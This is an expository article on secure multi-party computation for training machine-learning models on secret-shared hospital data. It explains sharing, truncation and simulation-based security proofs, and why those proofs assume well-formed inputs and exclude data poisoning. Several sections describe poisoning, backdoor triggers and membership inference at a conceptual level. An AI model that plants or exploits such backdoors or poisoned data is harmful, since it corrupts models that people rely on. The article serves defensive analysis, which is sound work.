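# Data poisoning and the assumption of well-formed inputs in privacy-preserving machine learning

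## How a model is trained on secret-shared data

Privacy-preserving machine learning (PPML) is the training or use of a model while the data, and sometimes the model, stay hidden from whoever does the computing. One way to do this is secure multi-party computation (MPC), a family of cryptographic protocols that let several parties compute a function of their inputs without learning anything beyond the agreed output. For example, hospitals or banks might want to train one model on their combined records but be unwilling to share those records, or legally barred from doing so.

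Most MPC protocols for machine learning come with a proof that limits what anyone can learn during the computation. The proofs usually assume that the organisations supplying the data have formatted it correctly and have not tampered with it. Designers of these protocols mostly do not consider data poisoning, which means contributing manipulated training data to change the model or make it leak. Damie, Peter and colleagues (2025) are unusually open about this in *Secure Sparse Matrix Multiplications and their Applications to Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*. They exclude poisoning "in line with related works" and assume that the owners' secret-shared inputs are well-formed. In *SafeNet*, Chaudhari, Jagielski and Oprea (2022) call untampered data an implicit assumption of such systems. What the assumption covers depends on what a data owner submits and what happens to it afterwards.

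### Hospitals and servers

In January 2024, a hospital in Munich and a hospital in Rome computed joint statistics on 48 cancer patients, 24 from each, without seeing each other's records. *Privacy-friendly evaluation of patient data with secure multiparty computation* (Ballhausen, Corradini et al., 2024) describes how software split each data item into secret shares, which reveal nothing until enough of them are combined, and spread the shares over three servers. Two servers belonged to the hospitals' side, and LMU Munich, a university, ran the third. As long as the three operators did not collude, no one could read an individual value, and the researcher could request only aggregates such as medians and counts.

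That project trained no model, but the same architecture can be used to train one. Suppose five hospitals want a model that uses a patient's age, tumour size and radiation dose to predict whether the tumour will shrink. Each hospital, called a data owner, splits each number in its records into shares, sends one share to each of three servers, and disconnects. The servers then train the model among themselves. Most recent PPML systems use this arrangement, which is called the outsourced setting.

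Every hospital could instead take part in the computation, but in 2017 Mohassel and Zhang gave two reasons against this in *SecureML*, an early and influential two-server system. The owners would have to stay involved throughout, and protocols for many parties scale badly when most of them may be dishonest. Damie and colleagues add that communication in secret-sharing protocols grows with the square of the number of computing parties, which rules out thousands of owners computing together. Three servers can serve any number of owners, but after the upload nobody still involved can see a raw record, so the servers cannot tell if one looks odd.

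### Encoding and sharing a number

Secret sharing works on whole numbers, so a fractional value such as a tumour diameter of 2.7 centimetres needs to be encoded first. The usual method is fixed-point encoding, which multiplies the value by 2^L, where L is the chosen number of binary places, and rounds the result. With L = 8, 2.7 becomes 2.7 × 256 = 691.2, which rounds to 691. Dividing 691 by 256 gives about 2.699, and a larger L reduces the error. Negative numbers use the top of the available range, so in a system that counts modulo 2^64, −2.7 becomes 2^64 − 691.

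Additive sharing then splits the integer into shares. Suppose arithmetic is modulo 16, so that 16 becomes 0 and 17 becomes 1. To share the number 5 between two servers, the owner draws a random number, say 11, and sends it to server A. Server B gets 5 − 11 = −6, which is 10 modulo 16. The two shares add up to 21, which is 5 modulo 16. Server B learns nothing about the secret from its 10, because each possible secret matches exactly one value of A's share, and all of those values were equally likely. With three servers, the owner draws two random numbers and computes the third share from them. For example, 5 could be split into 11, 2 and 8.

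The servers can add shared numbers without communicating. If the owner shares 5 as 11 and 10, and 3 as 14 and 5, with all arithmetic modulo 16, server A adds its two shares (11 + 14 = 25, which becomes 9) and server B adds its own (10 + 5 = 15). The new shares, 9 and 15, sum to 24, which becomes 8.

Multiplication is harder, since the product of two sums contains terms that mix A's shares with B's. The standard trick uses a precomputed random triple: shares of two random numbers a and b and of their product c = ab, prepared before any real data arrive. To multiply x = 5 by y = 3, the servers might hold:

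| Number | Server A's share | Server B's share | Hidden value |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | 11 | 10 | 5 |
| y | 14 | 5 | 3 |
| a | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| b | 12 | 6 | 2 |
| c = ab | 9 | 5 | 14 |

Both servers subtract locally and then reveal to each other x − a, which is 14 modulo 16, and y − b, which is 1. Neither number gives anything away, because a and b are random and act as masks. The product follows from the identity

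xy = c + (x − a)·b + (y − b)·a + (x − a)(y − b).

Each server computes its part from its own shares of a, b and c, and one of them adds the last term, which both know. Server A ends with 3 and server B with 12, which add up to 15. Each triple can be used for only one multiplication, because reusing its masks on other values would leak information about them. However, a system can safely mask a data matrix once and reuse that masked version throughout training.

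In Mohassel and Zhang's system, the two servers produce the triples jointly, using further cryptography. In a much faster variant, the data owners help, but this assumes that no server colludes with an owner. *CRYPTEN* (Knott, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2021), a software framework that brings MPC to users of the machine-learning library PyTorch, instead relies on a trusted third party to produce the triples.

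Multiplying two fixed-point numbers scaled by 2^L gives a product scaled by 2^(2L), so the servers must remove the L extra fractional bits after each multiplication. Mohassel and Zhang proved that each of two servers can drop these bits from its own share without communicating with the other. They also proved that the result is almost always off by at most one unit in the last place, provided the hidden number is small compared with the modulus. For typical settings, they put the chance of even one larger error in a whole training run at well under one in a thousand.

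### Training and release

Additions and multiplications go a long way. In linear regression, training by stochastic gradient descent (repeated small corrections, each computed from one record or a few) changes each coefficient w_j by the rule

w_j ← w_j − α(x·w − y)x_j,

where x is a patient's data, y the true outcome, x·w the current prediction and α the step size. There is nothing in the rule except sums and products, so the servers can run it on shares of x, y and w, and the coefficients remain hidden from the first step to the last. Neural networks also need comparisons, for instance to replace negative values with zero. For these, Knott and colleagues have the parties convert a shared number into shares of its individual bits and read off the sign bit, still in shared form. Curved functions such as the exponential get approximations.

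All of this makes training slow. In Mohassel and Zhang's 2017 experiments, logistic regression on 60,000 samples with 784 features took 29 seconds, including the time to prepare the triples, while a small three-layer neural network took 21,000 seconds, or nearly six hours. Hardware and protocols have improved a good deal since, but *Safeguarding biomedical AI* (Ay, Topaloglu and Zhang, 2026) still cites slowdowns of ten to more than a hundred times for deep learning, compared with ordinary computation.

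After training, the servers can pool their shares of w and give the hospitals the finished model, or they can leave it in shares. *UTrace* (Rose, Lycklama and colleagues, 2024) describes a service in which a doctor would submit a new patient's data in hidden form, the parties holding the model's shares would compute the prediction together, and the doctor would get back only the predicted label. Either way, the output, whether a model or a prediction, depends on the training data. Ay and colleagues stress that MPC protects the data only during the joint computation, and that a released model needs other protection.

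### Adversaries in the computation

Cryptographers classify the attackers a protocol can withstand by their behaviour and number. A passive (or semi-honest) adversary follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees. An active (or malicious) adversary may depart from the protocol in any way, such as by sending a wrong number during a multiplication. An honest-majority protocol is safe as long as fewer than half of the computing parties are corrupt, which means at most one of three servers. A dishonest-majority protocol tolerates more corrupt parties. Two-server protocols belong in the dishonest-majority group because one honest server out of two is not a majority.

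The stronger guarantees add overhead. When the servers use triples to multiply two hidden vectors, the amount of data they exchange grows with the vectors' length; Damie and colleagues point out that with an honest majority it can stay constant. Security against active adversaries adds further overhead. Knott and colleagues chose protection against passive corruption of all parties but one, because passive security was more efficient. De Viti, Anand and colleagues (2025) compared the performance of MPC protocols across many workloads and still name high overhead, especially with active security, as one barrier to adoption.

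The adversary in *SecureML* may corrupt one server and any number of data owners, but it is passive. A corrupt hospital in this model shares its data as the protocol prescribes and then tries to learn about the other hospitals' patients. The model does not cover a hospital that poisons its data, so Chaudhari and colleagues define a combined adversary with separate limits on how many servers it corrupts and how many owners' datasets it poisons.

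### Poisoning and inference

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines poisoning broadly as an attack during the training stage of a machine-learning algorithm, and distinguishes attacks by the attacker's aim. The simplest aim is to lower the model's overall accuracy. One of the five hospitals, or an intruder in its computers, could do this by swapping "shrank" and "did not shrink" in the outcome column. This may require a large proportion of bad records, and ordinary accuracy tests usually reveal the damage. A targeted attack aims to cause wrong predictions for a few chosen cases, such as one particular patient, while leaving the rest of the model's behaviour roughly unchanged.

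The third aim is a backdoor, a hidden rule that makes the model give the attacker's chosen answer whenever a trigger appears in the input. In the first published example, from 2017, the attackers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels. The trained classifier then gave the attackers' label to any image with the patch. Because the model behaves normally on inputs without the trigger, a good score on clean test data is weak evidence that it has no backdoor.

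Other attacks use the finished model to learn about the training data. Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training set. If the set consists of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record is in it reveals their diagnosis. Property inference recovers facts about the dataset as a whole, such as the fraction of patients with some sensitive attribute. MPC prevents neither attack, because both use an output that the parties agreed to release. An owner who poisons the data can also make these inferences easier.

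The main formal protection here is differential privacy, a bound on how much one record, or one owner's whole contribution, can change the output. In its common form, a randomised training procedure M satisfies it if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one such unit and for any set S of possible results,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ε means that the result would have been about as likely without the record; δ is a small allowance for exceptions. According to Ay and colleagues, biomedical studies often aim for ε of 2 or less, though there is no agreed threshold. Even at ε = 2, one record can make a result about 7.4 times as likely. The training procedure caps each record's effect on a correction step and adds random noise, which Mohassel and Zhang note that servers can add directly to the shared values. The cap also limits the effect of poisoned records, so researchers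 have proposed differential privacy as a defence against poisoning too. NIST warns that differential privacy may reduce accuracy.

### Three kinds of bad input

If one of the five hospitals submits bad input, the shares may be malformed, the number they encode may be invalid, or the number may be valid but misdescribe the patient.

**Inconsistent shares or messages.** In the two-server example above, an owner cannot send inconsistent shares, because any two numbers modulo 16 are a correct sharing of some value. But many schemes for three or more servers include redundancy. In Shamir's scheme, for example, each server's share is a point on a curve of limited degree, and any large enough group of servers can reconstruct the secret from its points. If an owner sends points that lie on no such curve, different groups of servers reconstruct different secrets. The textbook *An Introduction to Secret-Sharing-Based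 Secure Multiparty Computation* treats inconsistently distributed shares as a separate case under active security. This category also includes wrong messages sent later in the protocol.

Shares can be consistent even when the value they hide is in the wrong format or range. For example, a hospital can share the number 40 in a yes-or-no field that should hold a 0 or a 1, and the shares will still add up to 40. Such errors can be accidental. Ballhausen and colleagues report that one of the few practical problems in the Munich and Rome project was that the hospitals' data formats differed slightly, above all in how they wrote calendar dates. *Verifiable Distributed Aggregation Functions* (Cook, Patton and Schoppmann, 2026), a draft internet standard for collecting private statistics, specifies protocols that let servers detect an invalid measurement from a "malicious or misconfigured client"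 without seeing the measurement.

Correctly formatted data can still be false or manipulated. A record may contain a plausible age and dose but give the outcome as "did not shrink" for a patient whose tumour disappeared. Its shares are consistent and every field is in range. To find the error, someone would have to compare the record with the patient's file, which only the hospital has. Rose and colleagues observe that protocols that keep participants from deviating remain vulnerable to such data. They add that the usual remedy, searching the training set for suspicious samples and removing them, does not carry over directly to data that nobody may inspect.

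## Why security proofs leave the inputs alone

To prove a protocol secure, cryptographers compare it with an imaginary arrangement in which everyone hands their data to a trusted party. That party accepts both true and false records. A protocol can therefore be proven secure and still train a model on false records.

### The trusted party

Suppose three hospitals, North, South and East, want to know how many patients with a rare tumour they treated in total last year. In an imaginary setting that cryptographers call the ideal world, each hospital privately sends its count to a trusted party, which adds the counts, sends the total back to all three and reveals nothing else. The ideal functionality is the description of that party's task, including the inputs it takes, the function it computes and the outputs it returns. In the real world no such party exists, so the hospitals, or servers working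 for them, run a protocol instead.

Evans, Kolesnikov and Rosulek (2018), in *A Pragmatic Introduction to Secure Multi-Party Computation*, define security against active adversaries by comparing two experiments, one real and one ideal:

1. In the real experiment, the parties run the protocol. Honest parties use the inputs they hold, while an adversary decides every message that the corrupt parties send. The result consists of everything the corrupt parties saw, plus the honest parties' outputs.
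2. In the ideal experiment, a program called the simulator takes the adversary's place. It chooses inputs for the corrupt parties and sends them to the trusted party. The honest parties send their own.
3. The trusted party computes the function and returns the outputs.
4. Using only the corrupt parties' inputs and outputs, the simulator makes up a record of what they would have seen in a real run. The result of the ideal experiment is this made-up record, plus the honest parties' outputs.

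A protocol π is secure for a functionality F if for every adversary A there is a simulator Sim such that, whatever the honest parties' inputs,

Real(π, A) ≈ Ideal(F, Sim).

The sign ≈ means that no efficient test can tell the two results apart, except with negligible probability.

Security proofs use the simulator to establish privacy. In the example of the two servers that added 5 and 3 modulo 16, server B held the shares 10 and 5 and added them to get 15. If the servers then reveal the total, B also sees server A's share, which is 9, and learns that the total is 8. A simulator that knows the total but has never seen the 5 or the 3 can produce a record of the same kind. It draws two random numbers between 0 and 15 in place of B's shares. If these happen to be 10 and 5, it adds them to get 15 and calculates A's share as 8 − 15, which is 9 modulo 16. Since the simulator can generate everything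 B saw from the total alone, B has learned nothing beyond the total.

Suppose that North treated 12 patients, South 7 and East 20, for a true total of 39, but East reports 50 to the trusted party, which then returns 69. This output is correct under the definition, which requires only that the function be computed correctly on the submitted inputs. Privacy is also intact. East can subtract its 50 from 69 and learn that the other two hospitals treated 19 patients between them, but it would have learned the same by reporting its true count. A protocol that imitates the trusted party perfectly will also return 69. Cryptographers call what East did "input substitution".

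With other functions, substitution can change how much the output reveals. If the hospitals compute the largest of the three counts and East honestly submits 20, it receives 20 and learns only that neither of the others treated more than 20 patients. If East submits 0, it receives 12, which is another hospital's exact count. The privacy guarantee still holds, since 12 is the agreed output for the submitted numbers.

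*Secure Multi-Party Computation* (Goldreich, 1998) lists three things that no two-party protocol can prevent: a party may refuse to take part, substitute its input, or quit early. Because a party can always change its input before it enters the protocol, Goldreich writes that "there is no way to talk of the correct input to the protocol". The formal ideal world allows this substitution, so a malicious party with input z may send the trusted party any string z′ of the same length. In the version for an honest majority, the corrupt parties may pool their inputs and agree on replacements, but they must choose these without knowing the honest parties' inputs. A corrupt hospital therefore cannot arrange to report exactly one patient more than an honest one.

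### Active security

Active security does not rule out false inputs, because entering a false number does not violate the protocol. The protocol requires East to share its input, and East can follow every step with the false number 50.

As Evans and colleagues explain, a corrupt party, unlike an honest one, has no definite input, because its true count may sit in a file that its software never opens, and the other parties receive only messages. The simulator therefore determines from the adversary's behaviour which input would have had the same effect, a step known as extraction. If East's messages have the effect of a 50, the simulator sends 50 to the trusted party. East's true count of 20 appears nowhere in the definition, which covers all possible inputs of the honest parties and assigns none to the corrupt ones. Evans and colleagues remark that one could assign inputs to corrupt parties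 too, but that these would be mere "suggestions".

Active security does rule out behaviour that no single input could explain. East cannot make North receive a total of 69 while South receives 39, nor can it use 50 as its input in one step of a long computation and 20 in the next.

Zheng, Popa and colleagues (2019), in *Helen*, put a good deal of machinery into this kind of consistency. Their system lets a few organisations train a linear model together, and it keeps an honest organisation's data private even if all the others are actively malicious. Each organisation has a table X of features and a list y of outcomes. Before training, it computes two summaries,

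A = (XᵀX + ρI)⁻¹ and b = Xᵀy,

where ρ is a public constant and I is the identity matrix. It sends both to the others in encrypted form and proves, without revealing them, that A and b fit together. From then on it has to use the same summaries in every round, and it has to prove that it did.

To prove that A and b fit together, the organisation shows that it knows some matrices from which both summaries follow. It may pick those matrices itself, and the proof does not check them against its actual records. Zheng and colleagues argue that this does not weaken security, because the organisation could have chosen any X and y in the first place. Because the security definition allows input substitution, the proof takes less computation. A stricter system that required the summaries to come from one particular set of records would need additional evidence about those records.

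In the outsourced setting, hospitals appear only at the upload. The ideal functionality in Mohassel and Zhang's two-server system has two instructions. When owner i submits an input xᵢ, the trusted party stores it. When a server requests a function f, the trusted party computes

(y₁, …, yₘ) = f(x₁, …, xₘ)

and sends each owner its result. The instruction to store xᵢ comes with no condition. Mohassel and Zhang's adversary is passive, so it never swaps an input during the protocol. But their theorem holds for every collection of stored inputs, including one with a table that somebody falsified before the upload. In that case it guarantees faithful training on the falsified table.

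In the narrower threat model that Chaudhari and colleagues describe as usual for outsourced training, the adversary corrupts some of the servers but does not control the owners' datasets. If an owner uploads inconsistent shares, the security theorem does not apply to that run. Under a definition that allows actively corrupt owners, a secure protocol has to handle such an upload, either by rejecting it or by treating it as some definite input. Correctly formatted false data leave the theorem intact under either threat model, but can still ruin the trained model.

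### Exclusion and silence in published systems

Designers who explicitly exclude poisoning have different attacks in mind. Damie and colleagues, whose algorithms multiply secret-shared matrices that are mostly zeros, rule out owners who forge data to make the protocol reveal private information. Zheng and colleagues rule out a party that picks a bad dataset to alter the result.

In *Adversarial Attacks and Countermeasures on Private Training in MPC*, Escudero, Jagielski and colleagues study whether a cheating server can achieve the effects of data poisoning when the data are clean. To isolate this problem, they assume "for now" that nobody has tampered with the inputs. The same four researchers continued this work in *Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (Jagielski, Rachuri and colleagues, 2025).

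| Work | Adversary in the computation | Data owners' inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Mohassel and Zhang | Passive; one of two servers and any number of owners | No condition, and no mention of poisoning in the security definition |
| Zheng and colleagues | Active; all parties but one | Free choice of dataset; poisoning explicitly out of scope |
| Escudero and colleagues | Active; a minority of the servers | Explicit assumption that they are secret-shared and untampered |
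| Knott and colleagues | Passive; all parties but one | No mention of poisoning in the threat model |
| Damie and colleagues | Passive; a minority or a majority of the servers | Explicit exclusion of forged data; assumption of well-formed shares |
| Jagielski and colleagues | Active; corrupt servers | Assumption that outside clients have supplied them in secret-shared form |

Designers who leave poisoning out of their threat model may still be aware of it. Knott and colleagues do not mention poisoning where they define their adversary, but they later warn that computing on encrypted data may make poisoning attacks harder to detect. Stating the exclusion explicitly is still useful, because someone choosing a system for a group of hospitals could easily think "secure against malicious adversaries" covers a hospital that lies about its patients.

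Many systems do not offer active security. In 2025, Jagielski and colleagues cited eleven works on MPC-based machine learning that consider passive adversaries, and six implemented frameworks that are secure only against such adversaries. A passive party does not change its input, so the security definitions behind these systems do not cover a data owner who submits false data.

### Reasons for the exclusion

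Zheng and colleagues give the most direct reason, writing that MPC protocols generally do not protect against bad inputs "because there is no way ...". This is hard to dispute as far as truth goes. An addition works equally well with 20 or 50, and only East's files show which number is right.

However, the trusted party can run any program, including one that checks the inputs before using them. Suppose the three hospitals know that none of them can treat more than 30 such patients a year. They could agree that the trusted party replaces any count above 30 with zero. East's 50 would fail the check, but a false 30 would pass, so East could inflate the total by at most 10. To get this behaviour in the real world, designers write the check into the function and prove their protocol secure for the new function, using the same definition of security.

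Goldreich concedes in a footnote that if the other parties can verify a party's input, a protocol can prevent that party from substituting a different one. The party then has to choose between joining with its correct input and staying out. For instance, a laboratory could sign each test result, and the servers could verify the signature inside the computation. The signature would show where a result came from, but the hospitals would still have to trust the laboratory. The argument about truth is therefore a good reason not to promise true data, but a poor one for leaving the data's format, range and origin unchecked.

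Zheng and colleagues also call defences against poisoning "orthogonal" to their goal and suggest the parties can add them separately. Before training, the parties could check that inputs lie within certain intervals. During training, they could use cross-validation (repeatedly testing the model on held-back data) to identify parties whose data do not help the model. Afterwards, they could adjust the finished model or prune parts of it. In Helen, this last step is easy to separate from the cryptography because all parties receive the finished model and can work on it unencrypted.

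Repair is harder when the model stays in shares, because it must also run as a secure computation. Escudero and colleagues met this difficulty when they proposed a countermeasure to backdoors planted by cheating servers. They suggested running principal component analysis, which reduces data to their main directions of variation, before training, but doing this efficiently on secret-shared data was itself a challenge. Chaudhari and colleagues add that many backdoor defences work only for one family of neural networks trained on images. They also discuss DeepSight, a defence from federated learning (where owners keep their data and send model updates) that inspects each update before combining it with the others. Such inspection is difficult inside MPC and leaks information about the updates. Instead of adding an existing defence, they changed how the owners and servers divide the training.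 A designer can prove that a protocol is private without choosing a defence, but a suitable and practical one may not be available later.

Poisoning can also happen without cryptography. A hospital can put false records into an ordinary shared database, and Goldreich observes that parties can change their inputs even when a trusted party does the computation. On this view, MPC is good enough because it does as well as pooling the data.

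The comparison makes MPC look somewhat better than it is, because the trusted party in the definition only runs the agreed function and does not curate the data. Bad inputs are an old problem, but MPC removes some of the usual ways of dealing with them. People who pool records in the clear can look for duplicates, notice that one hospital reports far more failures than the rest, telephone that hospital, and recheck the records months later when the model performs badly. Servers that hold only shares cannot read the records, and Knott and colleagues note that nobody can inspect even the intermediate values of a computation unless all parties agree to reveal them.

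The harm from being unable to inspect the records depends on what inspection would have found. A reader might notice a column of swapped labels at once but could miss careful manipulation. Reading every record would therefore not guarantee the hospitals' safety, but it would give them more chances to catch crude errors and attacks, and a better starting point for an investigation.

Overhead is another common reason for choosing a weaker threat model, and it was part of why Knott and colleagues chose passive security. Escudero and colleagues cite a 2019 prediction protocol whose actively secure variants used about four times the resources of the passive ones, and they expected a larger gap for training complex models. Neither comparison measures the work of checking a hospital's table on arrival, because both concern stopping the computing parties from cheating. That check is done only once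 and may take much less work than the training.

Helen provides some evidence that a good design can keep such checks practical. In 2019, Zheng and colleagues estimated that a standard training algorithm in a general-purpose, actively secure system would take three months to train a linear regression model on data from four parties, each with 100,000 records of 90 features. Helen took less than three hours. Part of the saving came from a training method that takes only a few tens of rounds, and part came from the summaries A and b, whose size depends on the number of features and not on the number of records. The organisations prove that their hidden summaries fit together and lie within a permitted range, and the work this takes does not grow with the number of records either. This is possible because linear models can be trained from so little information about the data. Zheng and colleagues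 left extending their techniques to neural networks for future work.

Finally, hospitals and banks have reputations to lose. Jagielski and colleagues report this as an argument for passive security, since an established company will not cheat in the computation if the other participants might catch it. They reject this argument as it applies to servers, because they found ways for a server to cheat during training with practically no risk of detection. Their earlier workshop paper had a different emphasis, suggesting that active security might be unnecessary if the servers tested the finished model.

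The argument has a further weakness when applied to data owners, because reputation can deter a hospital from submitting false records only if someone notices them and traces them back to it. Even a protocol that catches every departure from its instructions will not catch false records, because submitting them is not a departure. Zheng and colleagues rely on deterrence against a party that withholds the final model from the others, since everyone can see who did it and legal action can follow, but false records leave no such evidence. A hospital's reputation also does not deter an intruder who breaks into its computers and alters its data.

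The argument is strongest for a few institutions that know each other, have signed contracts and can audit one another's files afterwards. Even they may not want to depend on it. Two large North American banks told Zheng and colleagues how they might use joint training to detect money laundering, but they were not comfortable trusting their competitors' behaviour where sensitive business data were concerned. They were worried about confidentiality, but it would be odd for a bank to distrust a competitor with its data and still trust that competitor completely to supply honest data.

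### A definition with poisoned owners

Chaudhari and colleagues observed in 2022 that the security definition for private training did not account for owners with poisoned data. They extended it to cover an adversary that both poisons the datasets of up to t of the m owners and corrupts up to T of the N servers. The adversary can coordinate the poisoned owners, for instance by planting the same backdoor trigger in all their datasets.

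The extended definition has its own ideal functionality. The trusted party receives shares of a dataset Dᵢ and an auxiliary input aᵢ from each owner i. It then computes

O = f(D₁, …, Dₘ, a₁, …, aₘ),

where f is the training algorithm, and gives the servers shares of the result O. A training protocol is secure if it meets two conditions. It must imitate this trusted party in the usual sense, and the trained model must be robust, which means that it predicts the right class for new samples with high probability despite the t poisoned datasets. Chaudhari and colleagues also describe a stronger adversary, who in addition studies the model's output to learn about the training data.

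The trusted party in this definition still does not check the datasets. A conventional training protocol could imitate it, so the protection has to come from the robustness condition, which constrains the choice of f. If the three hospitals compute the mean of their counts, East's false 50 raises it from 13 to 23, and a larger number would raise it further. If they compute the median, it is 12 with either East's true count or the false one, and it stays between 7 and 12 whatever East submits. Protocols for the mean and the median could be equally secure, in the sense of imitating a trusted party, but only the median limits what a single lying hospital can do.

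The robustness condition depends on the number t, which the owners have to agree on in advance. Like the assumption that at most one of three servers is corrupt, the choice of t is a judgement about people and organisations that a proof must take as given. If more than t hospitals submit poisoned data, the guarantee no longer holds, and the servers may have no way to detect this.

Chaudhari and colleagues also limit what a poisoned owner can do. It can choose any dataset, but it must secret-share that dataset with the servers and cannot interfere with the protocol afterwards. Their definition excludes owners whose shares do not combine into a dataset.

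## What "well-formed" means and which steps depend on it

Damie and colleagues assume that owners submit well-formed inputs but do not list the requirements. These differ between systems because each requirement comes from a step in the computation that gives the right answer only for certain inputs. An ordinary program often reports an error when it reads a badly formatted file, but servers that compute on secret shares usually continue, because shares of well-formed and malformed inputs both look like random numbers.

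### Consistent shares

Many three-server systems use replicated sharing, in which the owner splits a number into three pieces and gives each server two of them. If the owner splits 5 into 11, 2 and 8 modulo 16, server A gets 11 and 2, server B gets 2 and 8, and server C gets 8 and 11. Each server lacks one piece, so it learns nothing about the number on its own, but any two servers can reconstruct it together.

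This duplication lets the servers multiply without precomputed triples. If x = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and y = y₁ + y₂ + y₃, then xy is the sum of nine terms. Server A holds the first two pieces of both numbers, so it can compute x₁y₁ + x₁y₂ + x₂y₁ by itself. Servers B and C can each compute another three terms, and the three results add up to xy.

The sum is correct only if both holders of a piece have the same number. The owner sends the two copies separately, and neither server has access to the other's copy. If the copies differ, x no longer has a single value, so different pairs of servers can reconstruct different numbers. The nine terms then might not add up to the product of any two numbers the owners submitted.

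Shamir's scheme has a similar condition. Suppose an owner wants to share the number 5 among three servers, with arithmetic modulo 17. The owner picks a random line that has the value 5 at z = 0, such as 5 + 3z, and sends the servers its values at z = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of these points determine the line. If the servers also hold shares of the number 3 from the line 3 + 2z, those shares are 5, 7 and 9.

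To multiply, each server takes the product of its own two shares. Modulo 17, this gives 6, 9 and 7. These are points on the product of the two lines, which is a curve of degree 2, and a fixed weighted sum recovers the curve's value at zero:

3·6 − 3·9 + 7 = −2, which is 15 modulo 17.

Damie and colleagues explain that the shares lie on a polynomial of degree t, that multiplication raises the degree to 2t, and that the servers bring it back down to t by re-sharing their results. For the dot product of two vectors, the servers can add up their local products before re-sharing, so they only need to re-share once and the amount of data they exchange need not grow with the length of the vectors.

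The weighted sum produces a number from any three points, but that number is the product only if the owner's original points lay on a line. With three servers, the best time to check this is before the first multiplication, when two points determine the line and the third can be checked against it. Afterwards, the servers need all three points to determine the curve, so none is left over for a check. Damie and colleagues designed their algorithms for passive adversaries and include no such check. They note that protecting against active adversaries would require verifiable secret sharing, which lets recipients test whether their shares are consistent.

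A system can also have the servers create the shares. They generate shares of a random number r that none of them knows and send these to the owner, who adds them up to get r and sends x − r to every server. The servers can then turn their shares of r into shares of x. The owner still has to send every server the same value of x − r, but the servers can check this by comparing what they received, because x − r reveals nothing about x.

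### Numbers in range

In Mohassel and Zhang's two-server protocol, each server drops the extra fractional bits of a product from its own share. This works reliably only if the product itself is small compared with the modulus.

Suppose the arithmetic is modulo 256 and the servers need to drop the two lowest bits, which means dividing by 4 and rounding down. The hidden number is 37, so the result should be 9. With a random mask of 100, server A holds 37 + 100 = 137 and server B holds 256 − 100 = 156. Server A divides its share by 4 and rounds down to get 34. Server B subtracts its share from 256 to get 100, divides that by 4 to get 25, and subtracts 25 from 256 to get 231. The two results add up to 265, which is 9 modulo 256.

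With a mask of 240, the sum 37 + 240 exceeds 256, so server A holds 21 and server B holds 16. They end up with 5 and 196, which add up to 201 instead of 9. The input is the same as before, and the error comes only from the mask, which made server A's share wrap around. When the hidden number is 37, this happens with 37 of the 256 possible masks, and it happens more often for larger hidden numbers.

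Mohassel and Zhang turned this into a theorem. Let the arithmetic be modulo 2^l, and let the hidden number lie between −2^k and 2^k, where k is less than l − 1. After both servers have truncated their shares, the result is within one unit of the correct value with probability at least

1 − 2^(k + 1 − l).

The proof counts the masks that could make the result badly wrong. Such a mask must lie within about 2^k of either end of the range, as 2 × 2^k of the 2^l possible masks do.

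With 64-bit arithmetic, the size of the hidden numbers matters a great deal. One typical training run in Mohassel and Zhang, with 1,000 steps, batches of 128 records and 784 features, requires 912,000 truncations.

| Bound on the hidden number | Maximum chance of a large error in one truncation | Maximum expected number of large errors in the run |
|---|---|---|
| 2^32 | 2^−31, or about 1 in 2.1 billion | 0.0004 |
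| 2^60 | 2^−3, or 1 in 8 | 114,000 |

Both bounds fit into 64 bits, and the servers cannot tell from their shares which row applies, so they depend on the owners to scale the data properly before uploading it. In their 2017 experiment with images of handwritten digits, Mohassel and Zhang used pixel values between 0 and 1 with 8 fractional bits, and coefficients with 13. The product of a pixel and a coefficient therefore has 21 fractional bits, and its encoded value stays below 2^32 as long as its real value is below 2,048.

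Mohassel and Zhang also argue that a single large error would do little harm, since it would spoil one feature of one sample. They never saw such an error in their experiments. Their argument is convincing for the first row of the table, but they did not make it for a run with thousands of errors.

Well-scaled inputs do not fully guarantee the range either, because the theorem applies to every number the servers truncate, and the model's coefficients can grow during training. In *Client-Aided Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning*, Miao, Shi and colleagues (2024) explicitly assume that all intermediate values are small enough, citing earlier work.

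An older version of the documentation for MP-SPDZ, a software framework for MPC, states that the security implications of overflows "do not go beyond incorrect results". By that account, overflows do not compromise the secrecy of the computation, but they can still produce incorrect results, which is the concern of hospitals that want to use the trained model.

### Ordinary inputs and wrong predictions

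Even inputs with consistent shares and sensible values can lead to errors. *MPCDIFF* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2024) compared ordinary models with versions of the same models that ran under MPC. It tested only prediction with trained models, using three frameworks (CrypTen, TF-Encrypted and PySyft) and three tasks: recognising handwritten digits, predicting missed credit payments and predicting whether a bank's customers would open a deposit.

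For each combination, they started with one or two thousand ordinary test inputs and altered them slightly, keeping the changes that widened the gap between the two versions of the model. The two versions gave different answers on 1,055 of the 135,000 altered inputs. The altered digits were still easy to read, with an average change of about 0.002 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. The two versions also disagreed on between 18 and 41 of 2,000 unaltered digits, depending on the framework.

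Pang and colleagues traced the disagreements to two causes. One is limited precision. With 12 fractional bits, the encoding turns any positive value below 1/4096 into zero. The other is the approximation of curved functions. Both errors are small, but they can pass from one layer of a neural network to the next and change a close decision. These changes are barely visible in average accuracy, which for the digit model in CrypTen was 98.65 percent without MPC and 97.25 percent with it.

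In CrypTen and PySyft, the models handled the troublesome inputs best with 15 to 17 fractional bits. Above 18 bits, accuracy fell sharply because numbers overflowed. TF-Encrypted aborts if it detects overflow. Mohassel and Zhang's theorem describes the same trade-off between precision and range for two servers. One more fractional bit in each factor makes the hidden product four times as large, which quadruples the bound on the chance of a large error.

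Pang and colleagues repaired much of the damage by raising the precision to 16 bits and computing the most error-prone functions more accurately. Before the repair, a standard search that made 275,700 queries to the digit model in CrypTen found 100 misclassified images, including 57 that only the MPC version got wrong. Afterwards, a search of the same size found 19, including 3 that only the MPC version got wrong.

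A format check at upload would accept inputs like these, because the system's settings cause the errors. The study does not establish how much such errors affect training. Mohassel and Zhang found in 2017 that private linear regression behaved almost exactly like ordinary training when the coefficients had 13 fractional bits, but its accuracy fluctuated when they had 6.

### Bits and labels

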